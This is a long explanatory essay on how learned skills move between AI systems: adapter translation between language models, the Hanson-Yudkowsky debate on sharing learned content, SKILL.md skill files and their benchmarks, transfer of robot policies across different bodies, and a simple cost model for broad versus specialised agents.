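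That probably explains why a foreign adapter has so little effect here, while the one in the two-unit example did much more harm. A rank-16 adapter responds to only 16 of the 768 directions in each of these layers, and another model may rarely produce a strong signal in any of them. The researchers warn that perpendicular changes can't be the whole explanation, because a single rank-16 adapter trained on all seven models at once reached 89.34%. So a change that suits every model exists, but training the models separately doesn't produce it.

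### Using the old adapter as a starting point

If a developer can't tell from the weights which parts of two networks correspond, she can compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. In the swapped example, she could feed a few numbers into both networks and record the outputs of the hidden units. Unit 1 of the first network would always match unit 2 of the second. She could then add a small translation step before the adapter to swap the two signals, and the second network would correctly double positive numbers.

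GRAFT does this on a large scale. Dinh and colleagues ran about 65,000 tokens of text through an old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a new one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also handles images. They recorded the inputs to each layer in the old model, X_S, and in the new one, X_T, then calculated the matrix T that makes X_T T as close as possible to X_S. An old adapter placed after T receives approximately the signals it was trained on. GRAFT then trains that adapter further on the new task and merges T into the adapter's matrix A, so the result is an ordinary adapter that needs no extra computation in use.

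The team started with 28 adapters that other people had published for the older model. For each of ten new text tasks, it picked the adapter whose description best matched the task, used it as the starting point for training, and compared the result with a new adapter trained for the same number of steps on the same examples. Average accuracy was 83.3% when training started from an old adapter and 82.2% when it didn't. The largest gain was 4.6 points, on judging whether a story contains the answer to a question. Accuracy fell by about a point on another task.

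Part of this small gain may come from the greater capacity of some old adapters, which kept their original ranks of 8 to 128 while the new ones all had rank 16. The gain was larger on image tasks, at 2.1 points with adapters of matched size, but those old adapters came from the same base model, so they weren't moved between models. The experiment also measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show whether a firm could reach the same accuracy with fewer examples, which is where a good starting point might help most.

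### When retraining is better

If the tax firm still has its training returns, it should probably retrain the adapter. Training an adapter takes little compute compared with training a base model. GRAFT's text tasks used at most 3,000 examples each and a single graphics card. The firm would also have a known standard to compare a retrained adapter against. A translated adapter might do nothing, and the firm would have to test it on unseen returns to find out.

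Translating the weights is more attractive when the examples are gone, perhaps because a client asked the firm to delete them. But a firm that can still run the old model can use distillation instead, even if the two models don't resemble each other. Translation is most useful when the new model descends from the old one and the firm has hundreds of adapters to move. The firm could then at least translate them quickly to find out which ones still work well enough.

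### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sharing what AIs learn

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts from late 2008 on whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought this was likely. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many AI systems to improve together by trading with one another. Part of their argument was about whether AI systems could exchange learned skills, because a leader may keep its gains unless AIs can easily share what they learn.

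Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers of the time almost never reused each other's learned content. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not what a chess program had learned from them in a form that another program could use. The systems were too different, so it was easier to share the data and have each one learn for itself. He thought that even two AIs with the same code would have difficulty. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". They might build a common language by looking at the same apple, but that would take work. He allowed an exception for closely related AIs deliberately designed to trade learned content.

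Hanson replied that almost every new technology begins with many designs, then settles on a few. He said researchers ignored compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, whereas commercial developers try hard to follow standards and share components. He also thought that a capable AI would need an enormous amount of content, and that groups with shared standards could accumulate it faster than someone starting alone.

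In 2023 a blogger scored the debate's predictions and judged that Hanson was clearly right on this one. Nearly everyone had adopted neural networks, mostly transformers. Developers reused one network's internal representations in others, connected language models to images, and averaged the weights of image generators fine-tuned from the same model.

This verdict surprised several readers, who would have given the point to Yudkowsky. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Another thought it almost impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. A third replied that averaging weights works for language models too, if they share their starting weights and early training, and the second answered that this excludes most pairs of large models. Someone also suggested that nobody had tried very hard, because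 models trained on nearly the same text would learn little from each other.

### How the claims have held up

Hanson was right that designs would converge, but this helped sharing much less than he expected. The seven CLIP models had exactly the same design, yet adapters from six of them were useless in the seventh. The weight changes in separately trained models are nearly perpendicular, so "a different language" is a fair description of them.

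In the apple example, two AIs with the same code may share only a design, or they may also share everything they learned before they saw the apple. This distinction mattered less in 2008. In the second case, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Two adapters trained separately on the same base model had a similarity of 0.424, over 300 times the figure for adapters trained on different models, and each works in any copy of its base model without translation. This type of sharing is also common. Dinh and colleagues could collect dozens of published adapters for two Qwen models. This is much like the trade in standard components that Hanson predicted, except that the standard is a particular set of trained weights. Yudkowsky's exception for AIs designed to trade doesn't quite cover this sharing, because developers adopted LoRA mainly to make fine-tuning cheaper.

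Yudkowsky's observation that programmers have each AI redo the learning is still partly true. It is true when a company trains a new base model from random weights, and usually when a firm moves an adapter to an unrelated model. It isn't true for the many developers who start from someone else's base model, since they import far more learned content than they add. Yudkowsky was describing his own time, and he said that anyone who expected a change would have to argue for it.

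His idea of a common language built from shared experience anticipated GRAFT, which finds the correspondence between two models by showing both the same text. So far, GRAFT has produced a gain of about one point between two closely related models. Cross-LoRA's results are too uneven to show that translation works between unrelated families. The reader who thought direct exchange between language models was almost impossible was therefore too pessimistic about related models, but may still be right about unrelated ones. None of these experiments used a language model with more than about 7 billion weights, so they can't test Yudkowsky's suggestion that sharing would first become harder and then easier as AIs grew more sophisticated.

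Hanson's position on whether a leader's gains would stay local is stronger than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's argument required the other ways of transferring skills to be difficult too, but distillation passes skills between models with incompatible weights. The leading AI companies complain that rivals are copying their models' abilities this way, which is good evidence that learned content spreads even when its owner objects. Methods also spread. LoRA works on language models and image generators from many companies, although the adapters it produces don't transfer between them. A leader can slow this spread by restricting access to its model, and if nobody outside the company can use the model, rivals have no outputs to learn from.

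## Skills stored as text and code

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, but any language model can read a page of instructions. If the firm writes down how its agent prepares returns for country B, it can give the same skill file to next year's model or to one from another company. How well the new model prepares returns depends on whether it finds the file, what the file contains and what the model could already do.

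### What a skill file contains

The common format is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout. SKILL.md starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A folder for country B might contain two pages explaining the order of work, a table of tax rates and a script that recomputes the totals.

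A harness normally starts by putting only the name and description of each available skill into the context, not the whole folder. If a skill fits the job, the model loads the full instructions, and it opens the reference documents or runs the scripts only when it needs them. Developers call this progressive disclosure. A typical SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, so 200 of them would take up 240,000 tokens, while 200 descriptions of 30 tokens each take up only 6,000. The drawback is that an agent may never open a file with a vague description, such as "tax help", though it will probably open one described as "prepares annual company returns for country B".

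Like any written instructions, a skill file is useful only if the model can already do most of what it mentions. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' runs with and without skill files and classified the files' effects. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the file mainly kept the agent to a reliable procedure, such as the right order of set-up steps and checks, while in only 4.5% it mainly supplied missing facts. So a skill file usually makes a model more consistent at work it could already partly do.

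### From Voyager to SKILL.md

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the computer game Minecraft, had an early library of this kind. Its language model wrote a short program for each task, such as making a tool, and Voyager tried it in the game. If the program worked, Voyager stored it with a description so that it could find and reuse the program later. Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-DISCO* that Voyager saved one program per successful task and didn't merge near-duplicates.

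Voyager's programs worked only in Minecraft. SKILL.md files are mostly plain text, so any agent that can open files can use them, and people can write them without programming. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and about 2 million a few months later, although a skill that appears in several collections counts more than once. Of the folders they could download, 60% contained only a SKILL.md file. Average quality was 6.2 out of 12 on the team's own scale.

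### Writing a skill and testing it

A tax expert can write a good skill file from experience, but this takes time and the expert may forget a rare case. An agent can also write one from its own past attempts, but the result depends heavily on how good those attempts were. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed 59.4% of its attempts without a skill file. It passed 75.5% with files drawn from five successful runs, but only 51.6% with files drawn from five failed runs. When it was given cleaned-up records of the same successful runs in place of skill files, it passed 44.5%, perhaps because the records still contained dead ends. The test tasks matched the tasks used to write the files, so the gain could be smaller on less similar work.

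Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, use failures as well as successes. Their system pairs each failed run with the most similar successful one and looks for steps that the agent took in one and skipped in the other. It writes a skill from these differences, then has the same agent attempt a separate set of tasks with and without it:

net effect = (repairs − regressions) / number of tasks.

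A repair is a failure that becomes a success with the skill, and a regression is the reverse. Suppose the tax agent gets 80 of 100 returns right. A new skill file repairs 12 of the 20 bad returns but causes regressions in 5 of the good ones, for a net gain of 7 points. The system revises the skill several times, keeps the version with the largest net effect, and discards it if that effect isn't positive. Choosing the best of several versions makes that version look a little better than it is, so the final test needs fresh tasks. Average accuracy on fresh tasks rose by 3.3 to 10.1 points for all eight models the team tried.

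*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) applies a stricter test. When the agent gets a question wrong, a teacher model that has the correct answer writes a short correction, which must not reveal the answer. The system keeps the correction only if the agent can solve the question with it. The system then looks for corrections that also work on one another's questions, combines them into a more general skill, and keeps that skill only if the agent can still solve every question the corrections came from.

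One set of questions covers the rules on basketball teams' salaries. In one case, the agent approved two signings by the same team because it hadn't noticed that the first used a salary-cap exception that ruled out the second. The correction was to update the team's total salary and remaining exceptions after each signing. With the finished skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 32 of 45 questions correctly, up from 13. When the researchers left out the final test of combined skills, it answered only 22 correctly.

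Both methods need a reliable way to mark the agent's work. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one by having the system write its own tests. It searches documentation and the web for facts that a correct result must fit, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and turns them into tests. These tests agreed with the true outcome in only 60.7% of cases, and 43% of the results that passed were wrong. On a test of social reasoning, the score was 82.7% with three rounds of revision and 78.0% with ten, probably because later rounds fitted the skill to faulty tests. A firm that has old returns with a reviewer's verdict on each should use those instead of generated tests.

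### SkillsBench

SkillsBench measures how much well-written skills help. Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including science, finance and cybersecurity. They estimate that all but six would take a specialist more than an hour. A program marks each result pass or fail. Each skill file had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the solution to the test task. The agents had to find the right file themselves. The team ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task with the files and three times without.

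The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. One task was to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, agents made up their own statistical rules and passed 1.9% of the time. A file naming the method the US Geological Survey uses and the functions that carry it out raised this to 68.5%. Average gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in software engineering and mathematics, at 11.6 and 9.7. Models have probably had more training in the last two fields.

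A typical skill file would probably add less than 16.6 points, because the organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where the files made no measurable difference. They also took their skills from the best quarter of those available. The organisers didn't compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of a longer prompt.

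In 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 attempts at a task, and some drops were a single attempt, so several could be due to chance. But the run records also show signs of real causes. Some files prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach the model would have chosen itself, and some required software the agent couldn't get to work. A tax file that demands a full reconciliation might cause the same trouble for a company with twelve invoices, so it would help to include a line on when to skip the procedure.

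Longer files also seemed to help less. Scores rose by about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length files, but by 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest files. The groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the reason.

### When models write their own instructions

Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skill files before attempting the tasks. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no files. In 10 of 12 runs that the team examined with the Codex and Gemini command-line harnesses, the agent never opened the files it had written. Unopened files can't have misled the agent, so most of the drop in those two combinations may have other causes, including a few missing runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, writing the files sometimes used up effort that the task needed.

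When agents did read their own files, they could repeat a mistake with great confidence. In one task, the self-written file declared that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. (The organisers later changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is less damning than it first appeared.)

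Self-written skills helped more in some other experiments. On an earlier version of SkillsBench, Yan and colleagues found that files written in one pass raised GPT 5.2's score from 25.0% to 32.2% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 25.5% to 23.9%. In He and Yang's experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and used the skills, and its average over six sets of questions rose from 68.2 to 87.8. A model can evidently write useful instructions for itself, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the correct answers while writing, and the system tested each skill before keeping it, whereas the self-written files in SkillsBench were produced without answers or testing.

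### Giving one model's skills to another

Guo and colleagues tested whether one model's skills help other models. Their system took GPT-4o's successful runs on ALFWorld's household tasks and rewrote each as a program. It split the programs into parts, grouped the parts that followed the same pattern, and wrote one Python function for each group. One function visits the places where an object might be, one by one, opens those that can be opened, and takes the object when it finds it. The researchers gave the resulting library of five functions, unchanged, to six models for 134 new tasks. The last column shows the share of each model's failures that the library removed.

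| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 82% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 81% |

With the library, the small Qwen3.5-9B outperformed GPT-4o without it, although the skills came from GPT-4o's runs. Websites vary more than simulated kitchens, and a similar library for WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, helped much less. Five of the six models improved and the sixth stayed the same, but the largest gain was 8.6 points, and no model scored above 37.0% even with the skills.

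Skills transfer more easily as code, because the receiving model has less to do. In ALFWorld, the model only has to choose the right function and name the object it wants, and the function can then carry out as many as 33 actions. Written instructions leave more for the receiving model to do, but they can transfer too. He and Yang gave Qwen3.5-9B a library of skills written by a larger Qwen model and, separately, one written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its average accuracy on four sets of questions rose by 26.3 points with the Qwen library and 20.8 with the GPT-5.4 library. The Qwen library may have worked better because both models belong to the same family, but two libraries are too few to tell. Ma and colleagues also report that their skills work with models other than the one that produced them.

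Skills don't always transfer well between models. Yan and colleagues gave four weaker models the skill files that Opus 4.6 had produced by three methods. Files from two of the methods transferred reasonably well, but the weaker models did worse with files from the third, AutoSkill, than with none. The researchers suggest that AutoSkill's files were too closely tied to the model that wrote them. A simpler explanation is that the files weren't very good. They didn't help Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% without any skills.

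How much skill files help can also depend on the harness. In SkillsBench, the same files raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code but by 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Google's and OpenAI's models also gained more in their own companies' harnesses. A firm that moves its skill files to a new system should therefore test the model and harness together.

### Why weaker models often gain most

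Suppose a model succeeds at a share p of its tasks, and a skill repairs a share r of its failures and breaks a share b of its successes. The gain is then

(1 − p)r − pb.

If a skill repairs 60% of failures and breaks 5% of successes, a model that starts with a 50% success rate gains 27.5 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% gains only 1.5. The repair and break rates are the same for both models, but the stronger model has fewer failures to repair and more successes to lose.

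In ALFWorld, the models' gains differed mostly because their failure rates without the library differed. The library removed roughly four-fifths of the failures in five of the six models, both strong and weak. GPT-4o gained only 3 points because it had been failing only 3.7% of the time.

But a model can also be too weak to benefit. If it can't carry out the steps, r is small and most of its failures remain. Of the 18 SkillsBench combinations, the six with the lowest scores without skills gained an average of 17.2 points, the middle six 19.2 and the highest six 13.4. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1. So the models that benefit most are those that can follow the procedure but wouldn't have found it themselves. A good skill file may therefore let the firm use a cheaper model for tax returns, but probably not the cheapest one.

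### Finding the right file in a large library

An agent with three skill files can read them all, but an agent with thousands has to choose from short descriptions. Jiang and colleagues gave agents libraries that each contained one intended skill and other real skills. The intended skill made up 29.6% of the skills agents used when the library held 5 skills, and 3.3% when it held 100.

The agents were still choosing better than chance, since opening files at random would score 20% with 5 skills and 1% with 100. The success rate on the tasks also stayed about the same as the library grew. The researchers found that a related skill could sometimes help, and that opening the intended one didn't guarantee success. The success rate would also stay stable if many of the tasks didn't depend much on any skill.

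The tax firm has less room for error, since a file for country A may be almost identical to the one for country B and still produce a wrong return for B. A harness often searches a large library by turning each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for similar meanings. This finds tax files easily, but it may not distinguish two countries that differ only in how they treat entertainment. He and Yang had the same problem when combining corrections. When their system didn't test whether corrections worked on one another's questions, it merged some that sounded alike but required different methods, and DeepSeek's score on the basketball questions fell from 32 correct to 19. Their finished skills include instructions on when to use them and when not to, which would help the tax agent too.

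### Small steps or whole tasks

A skill for one step, such as matching a ledger with a bank statement, is useful in every country, while a skill for country B's whole return is useful only in B. This suggests that small skills should transfer better. However, Guo and colleagues argue that a skill for a single action saves the agent no work and a skill for a whole task is too specific, so their system keeps skills that each achieve one intermediate goal, such as finding an object.

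Their experiments don't show whether small or large skills work better. When they made skills from each successful run separately, without grouping similar parts, they got 43 overlapping skills instead of 5. With those 43 skills, GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld was 53.0%, compared with 96.3% with no skills. This suggests that a cluttered library can hurt performance, but the two libraries differed in the number of skills and the amount of duplication as well as in how specific the skills were. None of these studies compared small and large skills with everything else equal.

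An agent with small skills also has to combine them. Models that practised single operations got little better at long sequences, and reading about single operations may help just as little. The firm could write one short file for the whole return, with instructions on when to use the smaller files for reconciliation, depreciation and currency conversion.

### Is following instructions the same as having the skill?

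Written instructions are enough for some tasks but not for others. A guide to filing a change-of-address form lists what goes in each box, which boxes to leave blank and where to send the form, so anyone who can read and copy accurately can follow it correctly the first time. A chess guide explains how the pieces move, what they are worth and how to attack two of them at once with a knight, but a reader can memorize all of it and still lose a queen to that same attack in the next game.

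A guide of a few pages can cover nearly every case that arises with a form, but a chess guide leaves more to the reader. Chess has far more positions than any file could list, so the player has to notice which advice applies and work out what the opponent will do next. People learn this mostly through practice, and a language model that hasn't already learned it in training won't learn it from the guide. The guide may make a competent player more careful, much as most skill files make an agent more consistent.

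If a skill is the ability to do a class of tasks to a stated standard, it doesn't matter where the ability is stored. An agent that fills in 98 of 100 unfamiliar forms correctly with a guide open has the skill, even if the model would fail without the guide. More precisely, the model and the guide have the skill together. Many clerks also keep a guide on their desks and are still considered skilled.

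People usually expect someone with a skill to manage without the instructions, to cope when the instructions don't fit, and to notice when they are wrong, so one could object that a person who follows a recipe hasn't learned to cook. These abilities are reasonable to want, but they go beyond following instructions, and the firm can test each of them. It can take the file away, give the agent a company that the file doesn't cover, or put the wrong tax rate in the file and see whether the agent objects. An agent might pass the ordinary test and fail all three of these. That would be acceptable for the address form but dangerous for tax returns, where unusual companies are common and the rates change.

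If the folder in the chess example includes a chess program, the agent can beat almost anyone by passing the position to the program and playing the move it returns. The system as a whole plays excellent chess, but the model contributes almost nothing and may not be able to explain any of the moves. The model contributes more when it uses the ALFWorld functions, because it still has to plan the task.

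Written instructions are enough for some parts of a tax return, such as copying turnover into the right box. Other parts take judgement, such as deciding whether a payment to a director was a salary or a loan, and a skill file can guide that judgement but not replace it. An agent with access to 2 million skill files therefore has only the skills whose files it can find and follow well enough to meet the required standard, and the only way to count them is to test the agent on the tasks.

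## Transfer between robots with different bodies

The effect of a command depends on the robot's body, so an exact copy of a robot's weights may fail in a different body at a physical task that the original does well. By contrast, an exact copy of a tax agent's weights can work in any office, because preparing a tax return takes the same steps on any computer.

Suppose a network has learned to raise a robot's hand to a shelf 0.25 m above its shoulder. The arm is straight and turns only at the shoulder. If its length is L and its angle above horizontal is θ, the hand's height is

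h = L sin θ.

The original arm is 0.5 m long, so an angle of 30 degrees raises the hand to the shelf's height of 0.25 m. On a robot with a 0.6 m arm, the copied network gives the same command, so the hand rises to 0.30 m and misses the shelf by 5 cm. The longer arm needs an angle of arcsin(0.25/0.6), or about 24.6 degrees.

With a camera, the copied network might still work, since it could detect that the hand is too high and lower it. But this works only if its training included such corrections. Even then, the corrections may overshoot, because each degree of joint rotation moves the hand 20% further than on the original robot. The robot might find the shelf after a few tries but still spill a drink when pouring it.

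### Commanding hand positions

The network could instead output a target position for the hand, and ordinary software on each robot could calculate the joint angles from that position and the arm's measurements. This calculation is called inverse kinematics. For a height of 0.25 m, the software sets the short arm to 30 degrees and the long one to 24.6, without any change to the network.

This method handles differences in arm length and often in the number of joints, but the joints must be able to put the hand at the position the network specifies. At 24.6 degrees, the longer arm's hand is at the right height but 0.545 m in front of the shoulder instead of 0.433 m, which is 11 cm too far forward. No angle gets both the height and the forward distance right, because the hand of a straight 0.6 m arm is always 0.6 m from the shoulder, and the target is closer than that. If the arm had an elbow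 halfway along it, the hand could reach the same point as the short arm's, with the upper arm at about 63.6 degrees and the elbow bent down by 67.1 degrees.

Describing actions as hand positions doesn't account for differences between the hands themselves. A simple gripper needs one number for how far to close, while a five-fingered hand may have 22 separate movements to control. Camera placement also matters, because the same cup looks different from another angle. According to *WLA³* (2026), a model called Qwen-RobotManip describes hand movements relative to the camera. This should help when the camera is in a new place, though the model still has to recognise the cup from the new angle.

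Developers also have to agree on what the numbers describing a robot's actions represent. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined data from many laboratories by converting every robot's actions to seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. But it kept each laboratory's own coordinates and control scheme, so the same number could mean a position on one robot, a distance to move on another and a speed on a third.

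Even a consistent format may not help much. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared joint commands with hand-position commands for transferring tasks between robots, using earlier models from the same company, Physical Intelligence. Hand positions had no clear advantage. The networks already received camera images and joint readings, so they may have learned the geometry from those. Some tasks also require a different grasp on a different robot, and repeating the first robot's hand path would not produce it.

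### Telling the network which body it has

Another solution is to give the network a description of its body, such as the arm's length in the shelf example. Suppose the network trains on arms of 0.5 and 0.6 m and learns a straight-line relationship between length and angle that is correct for both. For a 0.55 m arm, the line gives 27.3 degrees, which puts the hand only 2 mm too high. For a 1 m arm, it gives 3.1 degrees, and the hand stops about 5 cm above the shoulder instead of the required 25 cm.

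A description is therefore most useful for bodies similar to those in the training data. It can cover length, the number of joints, the type of hand and the position of the cameras, but the label "five-fingered hand" won't help a network that has never controlled one. Some models build the differences between bodies into the network itself. According to *WLA³*, Being-H0.5 puts movements with the same meaning in the same place in its output, and has some parts that all bodies share and others that are used for only one body.

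### Training on many bodies

O'Neill's team collected more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. They trained two existing network designs on data from nine kinds of robot arm and called the resulting models RT-X. On several robots, RT-X did better than models trained only on that robot's data, so the transfer was positive. The work is now mainly of historical interest, because later experiments test whether a robot can do a task that only other robots have practised.

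Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. One set of weights controls a two-armed tabletop robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo, so the same weights can work in very different bodies if training has covered all of them.

ALOHA's data was mostly tabletop work, while the Franka data included hanging tools on a vertical panel. The team gave ALOHA ten tasks at the panel and ran similar tests on the other two robots. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly, while the full model did significantly better and fully completed some tasks.

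Data from other robots helped a robot more when it had little data of its own. ALOHA had plenty and gained little until the team added Motion Transfer, its method for finding what movements on different bodies have in common. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less. The team suggests the method may work less well when bodies differ as much as a humanoid and a pair of arms.

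The variety of tasks in the data also matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This is more direct evidence that variety helps than the comparisons between language-model experiments, though it concerns new tasks rather than new bodies.

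### Folding a shirt on another robot

In Physical Intelligence's most striking test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, though none of the company's folding data came from those arms. Most of the data came from small, light robots with two arms, while the UR5e arms are longer, much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts without further training. A separate model helped by generating pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, including a suitable grasp for the new arms.

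For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with the UR5e arms, and each made three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, which isn't possible with exactly 30 attempts, so the count may have been slightly different. With about 30 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%, so the result shows that π0.7 was in the same range as the operators, but not that it was equally good. The operators would also probably improve with practice, while π0.7 would need more training to improve.

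π0.7 moved the UR5e arms differently from how operators had moved the small robot. Operators usually tilted the small robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above. In another task, the small robot needed one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in, while π0.7 needed only one UR5e arm, which reaches higher. Ai and colleagues describe these as strategies the model discovered. It may instead have learned them from other UR5e tasks in its training data and applied them to shirts, which would still be a useful form of transfer.

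### Learning from human video

Video of people working is cheaper to collect than robot data, but it contains no robot commands. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as one more robot body. People did the tasks wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software located 17 points on each hand, and the researchers used some of them to calculate a position and orientation like those of a robot's gripper. They couldn't reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the model had to learn when to close the gripper from robot data alone.

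They then trained π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on equal parts human video and robot data from the most similar task. Each task had three to five hours of human video, which showed something the robot data did not.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score without video | Score with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
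| Clearing a table | New kitchen items | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are the share of attempts that succeeded completely, and the others measure how many items the robot put in the right place. Without the video, the robot put eggs in the cartons roughly at random, so it evidently learned the sorting rule from people. But each experiment had only 20 to 40 attempts. With 20 attempts, the dresser result would be a rise from 5 successes to 10, which could be due to chance. The spice rack result is harder to attribute to chance.

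The benefit depended on what π0.5 had learned beforehand. Versions with no robot training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, gained nothing from the video. Versions with at least three-quarters of the variety gained a lot, and gained more when their earlier training included other types of robot. In the more broadly trained versions, human and robot examples produced more similar activity inside the network. Kareer and colleagues think this similarity makes the transfer possible, although it could be a side effect of broader training.

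The model learned both what to do and how to move from the human video. In the spice rack and dresser tasks, it first chooses the next step in words and then produces the movement. When only the part that chooses steps had trained on human video, the part that controls movement followed some commands incorrectly. When told to pick up a spice bottle, it sometimes reached for one that was already in place.

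For the table-clearing task, the team also compared the three hours of human video with 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm, which took about seven and a half hours. Both helped, but less than data from the robot that had to do the job. On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as good as that robot's own data. *PhysBrain* (2025) uses first-person video to prepare a model before it trains on robot data, and reports that the model then needs less robot data and succeeds more often.

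### When a robot needs new demonstrations

π0.7's training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms used in the shirt experiment, such as putting a pouch in a backpack. Only the combination of robot and task was new, so the experiment doesn't show that π0.7 can control a robot it has never trained on. *WLA³* nevertheless describes the result as control of "a new embodiment". The transfer tests in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* have the same limitation, since the training data included data from all three robots.

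In these tests, a robot could do a task immediately when the model had learned the task on another robot and had learned to control this one through other tasks. But it was less reliable than on tasks it had trained for. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90% for those in the training data. The company ran these tests itself, and the researchers admit that with so much data it is hard to be sure a task is really new.

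If a model already controls a robot well, a person can sometimes teach it a new task by talking it through the steps. Researchers coached π0.7 through loading an air fryer with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". They then used instructions from sessions like this, without any demonstrations of the movements, to train a second model that directed the robot about as well as the human coach.

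A completely new body generally needs demonstrations. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind claims that its smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. It says this can work even when the shape, sensors and number of joints are very different. Recording 200 demonstrations at the pace of Kareer's 400 would take about 3.7 hours.

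Parada gives no success rates and doesn't say whether the 200 examples cover one task or several. If each task needed 200, teaching a new robot 50 tasks would take 10,000 demonstrations, or about 186 hours. If the examples mainly teach the model how the new body moves, most of those demonstrations would be unnecessary, because the robot could use what the model had learned on other bodies. But fine-tuning can't make up for a physical limit. A robot with one arm may be unable to hold a bag open and fill it at the same time, however many demonstrations it gets.

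## Whether training cost limits what one agent can do

If every new task takes hundreds of demonstrations, a robot's owner will stop adding tasks once the next one costs more than it is worth. The same reasoning applies to software agents, and the general argument is that training cost will keep any one agent narrow. Every skill takes data, practice and computing. An agent's existing skills make the next one cheaper to train, but the cost is still substantial. Developers can't cheaply get skills that others have trained, and every budget is limited. So an agent will have either few skills or so little training in each that a specialist beats it in every field.

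This argument combines three questions that can have different answers: whether one network can hold many skills, whether training one network is the cheapest way to get them, and whether any one company will do it. One network might have room for a thousand skills even if a thousand separate networks would cost less to train. A company might build neither the single network nor the separate ones because it couldn't earn the money back.

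### When a broad agent is cheaper

Suppose each skill takes 100 units of training if a separate agent learns it from scratch. A broad agent takes 20,000 units to build a foundation, then 10 more for each skill. For k skills, the separate agents take 100 × k units in total, and the broad agent takes 20,000 + 10 × k. These totals are equal at k = 20,000/90, or about 222.2, so the broad agent takes less training from 223 skills on. At 1,000 skills, it takes 30,000 units instead of 100,000.

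The result depends heavily on what each added skill costs:

| Cost of each added skill | Broad agent is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| 10 | 223 skills |
| 50 | 401 skills |
| 90 | 2,001 skills |
| 99 | 20,001 skills |
| 100 or more | never |

Each new skill may also cost more than the last, because training it can damage old skills that the developer then has to repair. Suppose the next skill costs 10 + 0.1k when the agent already has k skills. Training an agent with k skills then costs about 20,000 + 10k + 0.05k² in total, which is cheaper than training the skills separately only between 260 and 1,540 skills. Past 900 skills, each new one costs more than 100, so it is cheaper to train the rest separately.

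The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to train the foundation once, copy it, and train each copy on one skill. The total is also 20,000 + 10k, and the skills don't interfere with each other. So the model is a good argument for sharing a foundation, but it doesn't show that all the skills should be in one network.

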